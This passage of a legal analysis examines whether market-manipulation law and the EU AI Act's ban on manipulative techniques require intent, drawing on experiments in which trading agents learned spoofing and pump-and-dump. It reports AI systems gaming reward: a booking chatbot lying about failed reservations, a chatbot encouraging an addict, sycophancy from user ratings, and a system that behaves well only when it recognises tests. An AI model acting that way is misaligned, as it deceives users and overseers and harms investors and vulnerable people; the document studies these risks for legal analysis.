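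The court reasoned that Congress had treated manipulation as something that "can be illegal solely because of the actor's purpose". It pointed to section 9(a)(2), under which real trades can be illegal because of why someone made them. But the court was concerned that a rule based on purpose might deter honest investors, since an enthusiast who believes in a company may also buy huge amounts at high prices. It asked only whether the SEC's interpretation of the law was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference to agencies in 2024, but did not overturn earlier decisions that had relied on it.

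Later cases have mostly moved toward *Markowski*. In *Koch v. SEC*, Judge Henderson (2015) considered an investment adviser who had bought shares in small banks just before the market closed, to raise their closing price. The court held that manipulation requires intent but not success. In *Phillips*, the court also treated genuine currency trades as manipulation because of their purpose.

The two 2001 decisions may be closer in practice than they seem. Colkitt had little evidence of GFL's motives, and the share prices were falling sharply before and after the short sales, so he might have lost under either test. In *Markowski*, the SEC had testimony from the brokerage's own staff, including an employee who recalled Markowski saying that he didn't want to show any weakness in the firm's stocks. The SEC relied on such statements rather than on a disputed statistical analysis of the trading.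 A regulator would have to prove intent under either decision. Under *Markowski*, a bad purpose can be enough to make real trades illegal, while *Colkitt* also requires proof of deceptive conduct.

### The European Union's two systems

The EU requires intent for criminal sanctions against market manipulation but not for administrative ones. *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), better known as the Market Abuse Regulation, governs the administrative sanctions. Its Article 12(1)(a) defines manipulation without mentioning intent. Placing an order or making a trade is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures, or is likely to secure, the price at an abnormal or artificial level.

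The regulation explicitly covers algorithmic trading. Its examples of manipulation include orders and cancellations that create a misleading signal, whether or not anyone intended to cancel the orders when placing them. A European authority could therefore pursue a case like Coscia's without the programmer's testimony. Annex I lists outward signs that authorities should consider, such as orders that change the visible prices and are cancelled before execution, though these signs do not prove manipulation by themselves.

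A trader accused under Article 12(1)(a) has a defence if they can prove both that they had legitimate reasons for the conduct and that it conformed with an "accepted market practice", meaning one that a national regulator has formally approved. Regulators have approved very few. An honest motive is therefore not a complete defence, whereas in the United States the authority usually has to prove a bad motive.

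Intent may still matter in deciding whether an order is "misleading". The first copper trader's offer accurately showed that she was willing to sell, and the second trader's offer did not. That difference is hard to explain without referring to what each of them wanted. The first trader would probably do better to argue that her order was never misleading than to rely on the defence. But where a pattern of orders clearly misrepresents supply or demand, an authority can act on the pattern without considering what the trader intended.

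Under the regulation, spreading false information is manipulation if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false or misleading, which is a standard close to negligence. The same test applies to false figures submitted for a benchmark, a published rate used to set payments in contracts. A firm that never checked its figures could be liable even if it believed them.

Criminal law is narrower. A companion directive from the European Union (2014) requires member states to make market manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. They may also criminalize reckless or seriously negligent manipulation. So a trader who misled the market unintentionally could face a large fine in the EU but, in many countries, no risk of prison.

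The table compares the main provisions. The prison terms are maximums, and the EU figures are minimums that each country's maximum penalty must reach.

| Provision | Required mental state | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Civil penalties; damages for willful participation; up to 20 years in prison if willful |
| Exchange Act, section 10(b), and Rule 10b-5 | Scienter; for manipulation by trading, usually a purpose of distorting the price | Civil penalties, damages and industry bans; up to 20 years in prison if willful |
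| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | Civil penalties; up to 10 years in prison if willful |
| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Specific intent to cause an artificial price | Civil penalties; up to 10 years in prison |
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before execution | Civil penalties; up to 10 years in prison if knowing |
| US ban on disrupting the close | At least recklessness | Civil penalties; up to 10 years in prison if knowing |
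| US ban on violating bids and offers | None | Civil penalties; up to 10 years in prison if knowing |
| Market Abuse Regulation, misleading signals or artificial prices | None, but the trader can try to prove legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice | Fines of €5 million for individuals, and €15 million or 15% of annual turnover for companies |
| Market Abuse Regulation, false information and benchmark figures | Knew or ought to have known | The same fines |
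| EU directive on criminal sanctions | Intent | Four years in prison |

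## What happens when a trading algorithm learns to manipulate a market?

In simulated markets, trading algorithms built only to make a profit have learned to spoof and to push up prices before selling. If this happened on a real exchange, American authorities would struggle to prove spoofing, because perhaps nobody intended to cancel the orders. European authorities could fine the firm for sending misleading signals. In both places, the firm might also have broken duties to supervise, control or test its software.

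### A profit-seeking agent that learned to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulated a stock market with about 1,000 traders. Most traded on their own estimate of what the share was worth. Ten were high-frequency traders that predicted the price from the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, so a large fake order could fool them.

Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares, posted large bids just below the market price, waited for others to raise their bids, then sold the shares and cancelled its own bids. He used records of this program and of the honest traders to train a detector, a neural network that takes 20 consecutive actions and gives them a score between 0 and 1. On sequences not used in training, the detector rarely confused the spoofing program with the honest traders.

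He then replaced the handwritten program with an agent that learned by trial and error. It could buy immediately, bid slightly below the market, sell everything, cancel its bids, replace them or do nothing. Its score was its profit in dollars, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange. None of the six actions is manipulative by itself, and nothing in the score referred to spoofing.

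| Trader | Average daily profit | Detector score | Average daily result for most of the other high-frequency traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten honest program | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learning agent that could not post or cancel bids | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Handwritten spoofing program | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learning agent with all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
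| The same agent, steered away from suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |
| The same agent, with less reward for suspicious profits | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |

The agent with all six actions behaved much like the spoofing program and earned more. The last two rows show Byrd's two remedies, both of which use the detector during training. One makes an action less likely if it would make the agent's recent history look like spoofing. The other reduces the reward for a profitable sale in proportion to the detector's score, so a score of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the profit.

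Byrd concludes that the steered agents made good profits without learning to spoof. But they earned about 40 times as much as the honest program, and the traders most easily fooled by spoofing lost about 50 times as much to them as to the honest program. The steered agents may have found some other way to mislead these traders, as the booking chatbot did with its users. Byrd acknowledges that his method can discourage only behaviour that the detector recognizes.

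### Pumping up a price

A pump-and-dump trader buys to drive the price up and then sells to people who have followed the rise. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) tested whether software would find this strategy if its builder had no strategy in mind. His simulated market had 900 ordinary traders, who bought partly because a share looked cheap and partly because its price had been rising. The software acted as one more trader, with 800 opportunities to buy a share, sell a share or do nothing.

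Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It started with 10,000 random sequences of trades, tried each one in the market and kept the 400 most profitable. It replaced most of the others with combinations of those 400, made random changes and repeated the process for 1,500 generations. In the best sequence, the software bought heavily at the start. The ordinary traders saw the price rising and kept buying after the software slowed its purchases, and the software then sold to them at the higher price.

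Mizuta also ran the search as a backtest, the usual way of evaluating a trading strategy on past prices. The software's trades could not move those prices. The software bought shares while they were cheap, and no manipulation appeared. An algorithm can learn to manipulate prices only if it trains in a market that reacts to its trades, whether simulated or real.

Mizuta ran the full experiment only once, and the ordinary traders based their choices on the same random numbers in every trial. The winning sequence was therefore tailored to one market and could not be used in another. The result shows that a search for profit can find a pump-and-dump strategy, but not how easily it would do so in practice.

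### How a trader can profit from its own effect on the price

The mathematics of a simpler market shows where such a profit comes from. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a trader who starts and finishes with no shares. Every purchase pushes the price up for good, and every sale pushes it down. The trader also pays a cost on each order, which grows with the square of the order's size. The expected profit is:

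−Σ f(vₜ)(vₜ₊₁ + … + v_T) − κ Σ vₜ²

Here vₜ is the amount bought at step t, with sales counted as negative, and κ is the cost coefficient. The function f(v) is the lasting price change an order causes. For a purchase it equals θvᵟ, where θ is the impact coefficient and δ is the impact exponent, and for a sale it is the same size but negative. If δ is 1, impact is linear, so an order half as big moves the price half as much. If δ is well below 1, small orders move the price almost as much as large ones.

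Suppose θ is 0.0001 and κ is 0.0003, and the trader buys 0.07 units twice, then sells all 0.14. After the first purchase, the trader has a net 0.07 left to sell, and after the second, 0.14. The trader therefore gains the price change from one purchase multiplied by 0.21.

| | Impact exponent of 0.1 | Linear impact |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise caused by each purchase | 0.0000766 | 0.0000070 |
| Gain from the price rises | 0.00001610 | 0.00000147 |
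| Trading costs | 0.00000882 | 0.00000882 |
| Expected profit | +0.00000728 | −0.00000735 |

The trader knows nothing about the company and predicts nothing. The price's random movements average out to zero, so the expected profit comes entirely from the trader's own effect on the price. Doubling the size of each trade would turn the profit into a small loss, because the costs would quadruple while the gain would only slightly more than double. With linear impact and these coefficients, every series of trades that ends with no shares loses money on average.

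Tsaknaki and her co-authors gave a learning agent 21 steps in a market with an impact exponent of 0.1. The agent's only inputs were its holdings, the time and the price, and it was not given the formula for how trades move prices. After 500 practice runs, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one. The researchers compared it with a conventional program that was given the correct formula but had to estimate the coefficients from past trades. In 1,000 new simulations with moderate random price movements, the agent made a small but statistically reliable profit. The conventional program lost money on average when it used 500 past orders for its estimates, and roughly broke even with 5,000.

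Two features of the study make its result less worrying. When Tsaknaki and colleagues set the random movements to a level based on Microsoft's shares, neither the agent nor any other method made a reliable profit. The agent's reward, as the paper defines it, also favoured buying at every step, and the rules then forced it to sell at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign of that part of the reward, the agent sold first. The reward may simply have pushed the agent to trade in one direction, and doing so happens to be profitable in this market. Mizuta's software is better evidence that pump-and-dump trading can emerge from the search for profit alone.

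### Would an algorithm spoof a real exchange?

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas studied the problem with a mathematical model and real data in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023). They considered a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell all day and earns the gap between the two prices. Its algorithm tries to maximize profit but is penalized for holding, or owing, a large number of shares. It can place a small order or a large one, trade at once or do nothing.

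On the Nasdaq exchange in April 2023, an offer to sell Apple shares at the best price had a 19% chance of being accepted within a second when there were far more shares in the best bids than in the best offers, compared with 10% when offers dominated. A market maker who wants to sell might therefore improve its chances by first posting a large bid, to create an appearance of demand, and then making the real offer.

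Cartea and colleagues proved that if the chances of a trade follow this pattern, spoofing is part of the most profitable strategy for some range of risk tolerance. Any algorithm that finds the best strategy in that range will therefore learn to spoof. All six stocks they tested, including Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla, met the conditions. Spoofing became more common as the market maker's risk tolerance increased, and less attractive as the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed.

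The proof assumes that a large order always changes the balance of the order book. For most of the stocks, the result still held if the order failed to do this between a fifth and a half of the time, but for Cisco and Intel it had to work nearly every time. The proof also covers only the best strategy, and a real algorithm might settle on a worse one that does not involve spoofing.

The harm can be greater when several algorithms trade in the same market. In further simulations by Cartea and his co-authors, two market makers' algorithms learned to take advantage of each other's spoofing. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes research in which learning algorithms also colluded, keeping their profits unusually high by underreacting to information, without any agreement or communication. Collusion is a different offence from manipulation, but it also makes prices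 less informative.

### What the researchers built in

Some experiments are weaker evidence that algorithms learn to manipulate on their own, because the researchers supplied the manipulation. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave their agent ready-made actions for spoofing and for "pinging" (placing and quickly cancelling orders to find hidden buyers or sellers). The agent only had to learn when to use them. Cartea (2020) modelled an investor who spoofs on purpose and weighs the gains against an expected fine.

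| Study | What the researchers supplied | Did the manipulation emerge? |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Ready-made spoofing and pinging actions | No, only its timing |
| Cartea | A spoofing strategy and a fine | No, only how much to spoof |
| Cartea and colleagues | Ordinary orders, and large orders that expire before the next step | Partly, because the algorithm learned the sequence |
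| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Free choice of trades, a reward that favoured buying and a forced final sale | Partly |
| Byrd | Purchases, sales, bids and cancellations | Yes |
| Mizuta | Buying one share, selling one share or doing nothing | Yes |

### Who intended to cancel the order?

Suppose a firm trains an agent like Byrd's and lets it trade copper futures in Chicago. The agent buys contracts, posts large bids, sells when the price rises and cancels the bids. To prove spoofing, the authorities must show that someone made those bids intending to cancel them before execution.

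The engineers intended the agent to be able to cancel orders, as every trader must, and the managers intended it to make a profit. Nobody asked for a decoy, whereas Michael Coscia's programmer could testify that Coscia had asked for one. The order records might look just as bad as Coscia's, with large bids that almost never led to a trade, but a jury could no longer infer from them that a person had planned it. The spoofing ban applies to persons, so a plan that existed only in the software would not be enough unless it could be attributed to the firm.

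The authorities could try to rely on a cancellation rule that the engineers did write. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, every large order expires before the next step, so a firm that set this rule certainly intended to withdraw any that nobody accepted. But a trader who places a fill-or-kill order, which is legal, has the same intention. The algorithm also sometimes did better when someone accepted its large order, because it could resell quickly into the demand it had created. In the paper's example using Amazon shares, spoofing was worthwhile only in such cases. An order like this can mislead the market even though it isn't placed out of a wish to avoid the trade, so it fits the American definition badly.

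The firm's position would change if it learned what was happening. If a compliance officer told the managers that the large bids disappeared whenever the agent had sold its contracts, they would know that it was placing bids it would cancel. If they then left it running, a prosecutor could argue that they had adopted the strategy as their own. The firm could reply that knowing the bids would be cancelled is not the same as intending it, but a jury might not accept that after a clear warning.

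### Recklessness and misleading signals

Because recklessness is not enough for spoofing, Byrd suggests that inadvertent spoofing by a learning agent might not currently be a violation. The CFTC could instead use Rule 180.1, which covers the reckless use of a manipulative scheme. It would argue that the firm ignored an obvious risk by letting a profit-seeking agent post and cancel bids without testing it for spoofing. That argument has been stronger since 2022, when Byrd's paper described almost exactly this result.

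The charge would still be difficult. The firm could argue that nobody used a scheme, and courts usually want proof of a purpose when the alleged manipulation consists of trading. The CFTC could answer that the bids gave other traders false information, and that a firm can be reckless about false information whether it appears in a report or in an order book. This argument is weaker for Mizuta's software, whose trades were genuine. Without a purpose of moving the price, its early purchases look like an ordinary bet on a rising share. A charge under Rule 180.2 would probably fail in both cases, because that rule requires specific intent to create an artificial price.

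Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, the authority would have to show only that the bids were likely to give a misleading signal about demand. It could point to their size, their effect on the price and their cancellation after each sale. The firm's ignorance would not be a defence, although it might reduce the fine. The firm would also be unlikely to find an accepted market practice that covered this pattern.

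Pump-and-dump trading would be harder to punish even there. The authority could argue that the purchases fixed the price at an artificial level, but all large purchases raise prices. It would have a reasonable case against Mizuta's software, which bought heavily, let other traders push the price above the share's underlying value and then sold. Its case would be much weaker in the market that Tsaknaki and her co-authors studied, where the gains were tiny. Economists call any such profitable round trip "price manipulation", but the legal definition is narrower.

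### Duties to supervise and control trading

A firm can also break the law by supervising its software poorly, even if nobody proves manipulation. In the United States, CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires most registered firms to supervise their business diligently, and the CFTC treats a failure to do so as a violation in its own right. In the copper example, the CFTC could ask who reviewed the agent's orders, what alerts the firm had set and how it responded to them. But many firms that trade only their own money do not have to register, so the rule does not apply to them.

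The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that stop certain orders before they reach the market, including orders that exceed a credit limit or appear to be mistakes. In 2013 the broker Knight Capital paid $12 million in the first case under this rule, after faulty software sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC did not need to show that anyone had wanted this to happen.

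These controls are much better at catching a runaway program than a spoofing agent. They mostly check the price and size of each order, and every one of the agent's bids could pass. Byrd points out that spoofing consists of individually acceptable actions, so a firm would have to monitor sequences of orders as well. He recommends that regulators encourage or require firms to use several detectors together. According to Cartea and colleagues, the SEC has approved a rule that requires developers of trading algorithms to register as securities traders. The rule makes it harder for developers to claim that market regulation is not their responsibility, but it does not specify how to test a learning system.

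The CFTC once proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have set detailed duties, including testing, for firms that use trading algorithms. In 2020 it withdrew the proposal and adopted broader principles that require exchanges to manage the risks of electronic trading.

### Europe's duty to test trading algorithms

The EU requires the firms themselves to test their algorithms. Article 17 of MiFID II, its main directive on investment firms, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have controls ensuring that its systems cannot be used in a way that breaks the Market Abuse Regulation. A more detailed regulation, RTS 6, requires the firm to test an algorithm before using it or substantially updating it, to ensure that it does not behave in an unintended way or contribute to disorderly trading. Under RTS 7, a companion regulation for exchanges, an exchange's members must certify that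 they have tested their algorithms.

These rules suit emergent manipulation unusually well because the tests are meant to find unintended behaviour. RTS 6 also requires firms to use an automated surveillance system to monitor their trading for signs of manipulation, and to be able to cancel all their open orders at once in an emergency. In the copper example, an authority could base a case on missing tests or ignored alerts even if it could not show that a particular bid was misleading.

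But a firm could test the agent and still miss the manipulation. A backtest would not show how other traders would react to the agent's bids. If the agent had learned to spoof in a simulator that reacts to its orders, the firm would need a similar simulator to see whether the spoofing worked. The firm could also run a manipulation detector on the agent's orders, which would not require simulating other traders' reactions. RTS 6 does not require firms to use either method to look for learned manipulation, so whether a test was adequate is open to argument.

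RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm again after a substantial update, but an agent that keeps learning after its release changes in many small steps. Each step may look minor, although together they could turn a legitimate strategy into spoofing. RTS 6 also requires firms to review their algorithms every year, which is a long interval for a system that trades thousands of times a day. A cautious firm would stop the learning before release or repeat the tests regularly.

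### What scholars and regulators say

Legal scholars noticed the gap in American law before most of these experiments. Mizuta cites Gregory Scopino, who suggested that a person who builds an AI trader without intending manipulation may escape liability if it manipulates the market. In a 2021 article on machine learning and capital markets, Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl argued that "black box" trading systems can undermine laws based on intent and causation. If many algorithms react to one another within milliseconds, proving which one moved the price may be as hard as proving intent. The EU's signals test reduces both problems because an order need only be likely to mislead.

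Gina-Gail Fletcher's *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, also from 2021, argues that a law focused on intent does not adequately deter manipulation by algorithms. The experiments help explain why. In Cartea's 2020 model, the investor spoofs less as the expected fine rises, and a large enough fine can stop the spoofing altogether. A learning agent will respond the same way only if its score includes the fine or something similar, such as Byrd's penalty for suspicious profits. Adding such a penalty costs the firm money, as Byrd's steered agents earned about a third as much as the agent that spoofed. A firm that expects to escape liability for unintended spoofing has little financial reason to accept that loss.

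Regulators have begun to describe the same risk. Cartea and colleagues note that the OECD and the Dutch markets regulator expressed concern in 2021 and 2023 about algorithms learning to manipulate markets. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading systems might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. It added that such systems could help bring about collusion or manipulation without their human managers intending it or knowing about it.

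FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, similarly warned in its 2026 oversight report that a badly designed reward could lead an AI agent to make decisions that harm investors, firms or markets. Neither statement created a new offence, but a firm that trains a trading agent on profit alone would now find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent might learn.

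## Does the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques require intent?

The European Commission interprets the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques as not requiring intent. On this reading, a company can break the ban by selling or using an AI system that learned by itself to manipulate people. But the Commission also considers whether the company could have foreseen the problem and took sensible precautions, so the ban works much like a negligence rule. No court appears to have ruled on this interpretation, and one argument against it is that the ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques.

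### What the ban covers

Article 5 of the Act prohibits a short list of practices outright, and manipulation comes first. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, and a breach requires all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
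3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies both to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them professionally. If an airline's assistant manipulates customers, an authority could pursue the airline, the company that built the assistant, or both. *Prohibited practices*, a summary of the guidelines by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that "use" covers any time after a system's release. So the ban still covers a chatbot that becomes manipulative a year after release by learning from its users' ratings.

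The shop's A/B testing software probably is not an AI system under the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and a program that compares two sales totals hardly does that. A model that builds a new checkout page for every visitor would be much more likely to qualify.

### How the wording came about

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, was narrower. It covered only subliminal techniques, and only when someone used them "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It would not have covered emergent manipulation, such as a chatbot that flatters people or lies about a booking, because the chatbot does this in text people can read, which isn't subliminal, and nobody deploys it in order to distort their behaviour.

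In December 2022 the Council changed "in order to" in the draft ban to "with the objective to or the effect of". The European Parliament used the same phrase in its version of June 2023. Parliament also extended the ban beyond subliminal techniques to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, and it required the harm to be significant. The final text combines these changes. The legislators therefore added "purposefully" while widening the ban, after they had already changed the next phrase so that it no longer required an aim.

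### Does "purposefully" require a person with a purpose?

The word "purposefully" normally implies intent. Other language versions of the Act, which have equal legal force, are more explicit. The Danish text uses *bevidst* (consciously), the French *délibérément* (deliberately) and the German *absichtlich* (intentionally). If the ban applies only when a person chose the manipulative technique on purpose, it would miss most emergent manipulation, and the word "effect" would do little to extend the ban to it.

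A company's lawyer could argue that the two phrases are consistent, because the purpose concerns the technique and the effect concerns the result. Suppose a designer adds a fake countdown timer to an AI loan adviser, hoping to hurry customers a little, and some of them panic and take out loans that ruin them. The designer chose a manipulative technique on purpose, but the serious distortion of customers' decisions was only an effect. On this reading, neither phrase is redundant, and an AI system that invented the timer by itself would fall outside the ban.

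The Act's preamble gives this argument some support. Recital 29 states that the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm, but it makes no similar statement about an intention to manipulate. It also warns that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from factors outside the AI system that the provider or deployer could not control or reasonably foresee. That warning would be unnecessary if intention never mattered. Recital 28 refers to the misuse of AI and to "tools" for manipulation, which suggests that the manipulator is a person using the AI.

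The odd warning is probably left over from the 2021 proposal, which contained a very similar sentence. The ban depended on intention then, and the legislators seem to have kept the sentence after changing the rule. The rest of recital 29 suggests that intent is not required. It repeats the words "the objective to or the effect of", and it refers only to "other manipulative or deceptive techniques" where the article has "purposefully manipulative". A drafter who thought purpose was essential would be unlikely to leave it out of the explanation.

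### The Commission's answer

The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading of the ban. Paragraph 67 of the version published in February 2025 defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are "designed or objectively aim to" influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The word "objectively" shifts the focus from what someone was thinking to what the technique is for. The Commission adds in the same paragraph that neither the company nor the system has to intend harm. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to start from them.

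Paragraph 69 goes further and applies the ban to AI systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The Commission reasons that the article prohibits systems that deploy certain techniques, and a system can itself deploy them. It describes two ways this can happen. A system may learn manipulation from training data that contain many examples of it, a point for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings as the score, can also be "gamed" through manipulation. The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues fits this second description almost exactly.

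A technique can be purposeful, in a sense, even if no person had the purpose. Pepp and her co-authors proposed that a feature manipulates people only if it is there partly because of its influence on them, and a trick that training reinforced meets this condition. The chatbot encourages the gambler because encouragement earned high ratings, much as a thorn is there because it keeps animals away. The argument is weaker under the Danish version of the Act, whose word for "purposefully" suggests consciousness, since something can have a function, as a thorn does, without being conscious.

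Denmark's regulator, the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), nevertheless accepts the broad reading. It explains in its guidance, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* (2025), that the company need not have consciously intended the system to use manipulative or deceptive techniques, because the system may have developed them over time.

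### Deception may be easier to reach

The phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" is ambiguous in a way that could decide a case, because "purposefully" may apply to both adjectives or only to the first. In paragraph 63, the European Commission lists purposefully manipulative techniques and deceptive techniques as separate types, using the adverb only for the first. In paragraph 70, it defines deception as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice.

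If a court accepted this, it could require a human purpose for manipulation and still apply the ban to a system that learned to lie. The booking chatbot first lied about failed reservations, which was deceptive, and then switched to talking people out of their trips, which was manipulative at most. Its maker could argue that nobody chose the second technique on purpose, and the penalty for deception would then encourage manipulation.

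Paragraph 73 confirms that the ban can cover deception that no human intended, including deception that a system learns because it improves performance at its task. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns to recognise tests, behaves well during them and resumes its bad behaviour afterwards. This system deceives its testers. Presumably it distorts their decision to release it, and the harm falls on the people who use it later.

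### Whose objective?

Paragraph 76 of the guidelines states that intent is "not a necessary requirement" for the condition on distorted behaviour, because the article also covers techniques that merely have the effect of distortion. Paragraph 83 likewise does not require the company to intend to distort behaviour, but treats such intent as enough to meet the condition.

The Commission illustrates this with a chatbot built to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack or another serious health problem, and didn't take adequate measures to prevent that harm, the ban applies even though the provider didn't want any of this to happen.

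In paragraph 82, the European Commission adds that the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or "the system itself", within the implicit objectives that the system may pursue. It bases this on the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for objectives that nobody explicitly programmed. An authority would rarely need this argument, since it can rely on the effect of distorting behaviour instead. The argument could matter if an authority caught a manipulative system before it had much evidence of what the system did to people. But the authority would then have to establish the system's objective, which is harder than it may appear.

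### A test that resembles negligence

So far the ban looks like an effects-based rule, meaning a company violates it by what its system does. But other paragraphs of the guidelines make it closer to a fault-based rule.

Paragraph 69 extends the ban to manipulation that no human intended, but with an exception. A system does not count as deploying purposefully manipulative techniques if its manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Paragraph 73 has a similar exception for hallucinations, which is most likely to apply if the provider warned users about the system's limits, built in safeguards and did not intend the system for sensitive areas such as health or elections.

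According to paragraph 94, it is "particularly relevant" whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent or reduce it. Paragraph 40 applies the same idea before release. Providers should not put a system on the market that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and they should build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable problems, as far as is feasible and proportionate. The European Commission recommends measures such as clear information about what a system can do, user controls, and adherence to industry standards for safe development.

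A judge in a negligence case asks nearly the same questions. But the victim in such a case must usually have suffered some loss, whereas an authority can apply the ban when significant harm is only likely. The ban also requires that the system distorted people's decisions, so carelessness alone does not break it.

The AI Act is more lenient on this point than the EU's general law on misleading customers. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the Austrian travel agency that advertised exclusive hotel rooms broke the rules even though it had been careful. Under the AI Act, a company that had been equally careful would have a reasonable defence.

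The usefulness of the defence depends on what a reasonable company should know, and the guidelines have raised that standard. Since February 2025, providers have been able to read in them that training a chatbot on its users' approval can produce manipulation. Less than three months later, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy in its launch process. OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that the risk was unforeseeable, but showing that the update broke the ban would also require proof that the chatbot distorted particular decisions and made significant harm likely.

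### What counts as incidental?

The Commission cannot mean "incidental" to include everything a provider did not aim for, because the same paragraph covers systems that learned manipulation "regardless of whether the provider intends it". A provider might still argue for that reading, which could let a lot of emergent manipulation through.

A more plausible line separates behaviour that training rewarded from behaviour that arose by accident. A chatbot that invents a hotel has usually made a mistake. The booking chatbot, however, repeatedly told users that failed reservations had succeeded because training had rewarded that behaviour with better ratings. If courts drew the line there, emergent manipulation would almost never be incidental, since by definition the system learned it through reward. A provider's precautions would then matter only under paragraph 94, in deciding whether the provider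 could have foreseen the harm.

The guidelines do not clearly settle whether a provider can break the ban despite taking careful precautions. Suppose a provider filters its training data, tests the finished chatbot thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, but the chatbot has still learned a form of pressure that no researcher has described. It persuades a man to stop taking his heart medication, and he dies. Article 5(1)(a) does not mention foreseeability or precautions, and the words "reasonably likely" apply to harm that has not happened yet. His family could therefore argue that the provider broke the ban however careful it had been.

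Recital 29 would not obviously help the provider, because it excludes distortion that results from factors external to the AI system, and a habit that the chatbot learned in training is not external to it. Paragraph 96 of the guidelines gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider could not have known about. The provider would do better to rely on paragraph 57, in which the Commission concludes that authorities should interpret all the prohibitions narrowly, because breaches interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. The provider could also argue that the Commission's repeated references to safeguards would make little sense if safeguards were no defence once someone was hurt. Under the guidelines, the provider seems more likely to win, but a court that looked mainly at the Act's text could rule against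 it.

Even if the careful provider had broken the ban, it might not have to pay a fine. The Act requires authorities to consider "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" when they set the amount. The EU's data protection regulation contains the same words, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023) the Court of Justice held that authorities can fine a company under that regulation only if it acted intentionally or negligently. If the court took the same view of the AI Act, an authority could order the provider to withdraw the chatbot but could not fine it. The argument against this view is that another article of the Act expressly limits fines on providers of general-purpose models to intentional or negligent breaches, while the article on fines for prohibited practices has no such limit.

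### How much harm is enough?

For most of the behaviour in the experiments, the requirement of significant harm would be a bigger obstacle than intent. The Act does not define "significant harm". The European Commission includes physical, psychological and financial harm, and suggests that authorities consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor. Harm that builds up slowly can count, such as growing emotional dependence on a companion app that ends in suicidal behaviour.

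| What the AI system does | Likely harm | Is it significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Urges a recovering addict to take methamphetamine | Relapse, illness or death | Almost certainly |
| Uses an airline customer's money trouble to replace a $420 refund with a $150 voucher | Loss of cash the customer urgently needs | Possibly, because the customer is vulnerable |
| Reports that a failed restaurant booking has succeeded | A spoiled evening | Almost certainly not |
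| Adds a $12 warranty that customers do not notice | A small loss for each of many people | Unclear |
| Flatters a user | Often none | Not by itself |

Official guidance is inconsistent on cases like the $12 warranty. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", and a $12 loss is not for most people. Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, however, counts it as significant harm when a large number of people each lose a smaller amount that is inconvenient in everyday life. An AI system that took $12 from each of a million customers might therefore break the ban in Denmark but not in a country whose authority follows the Commission more closely. Optimizers do best at this kind of manipulation because few people complain about losing a small amount.

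The Danish agency warns, however, that it will be hard to prove that harm is reasonably likely before any has occurred. It expects that a good deal will be needed for the ban to apply where there has been no actual, direct harm.

### When the victim is vulnerable

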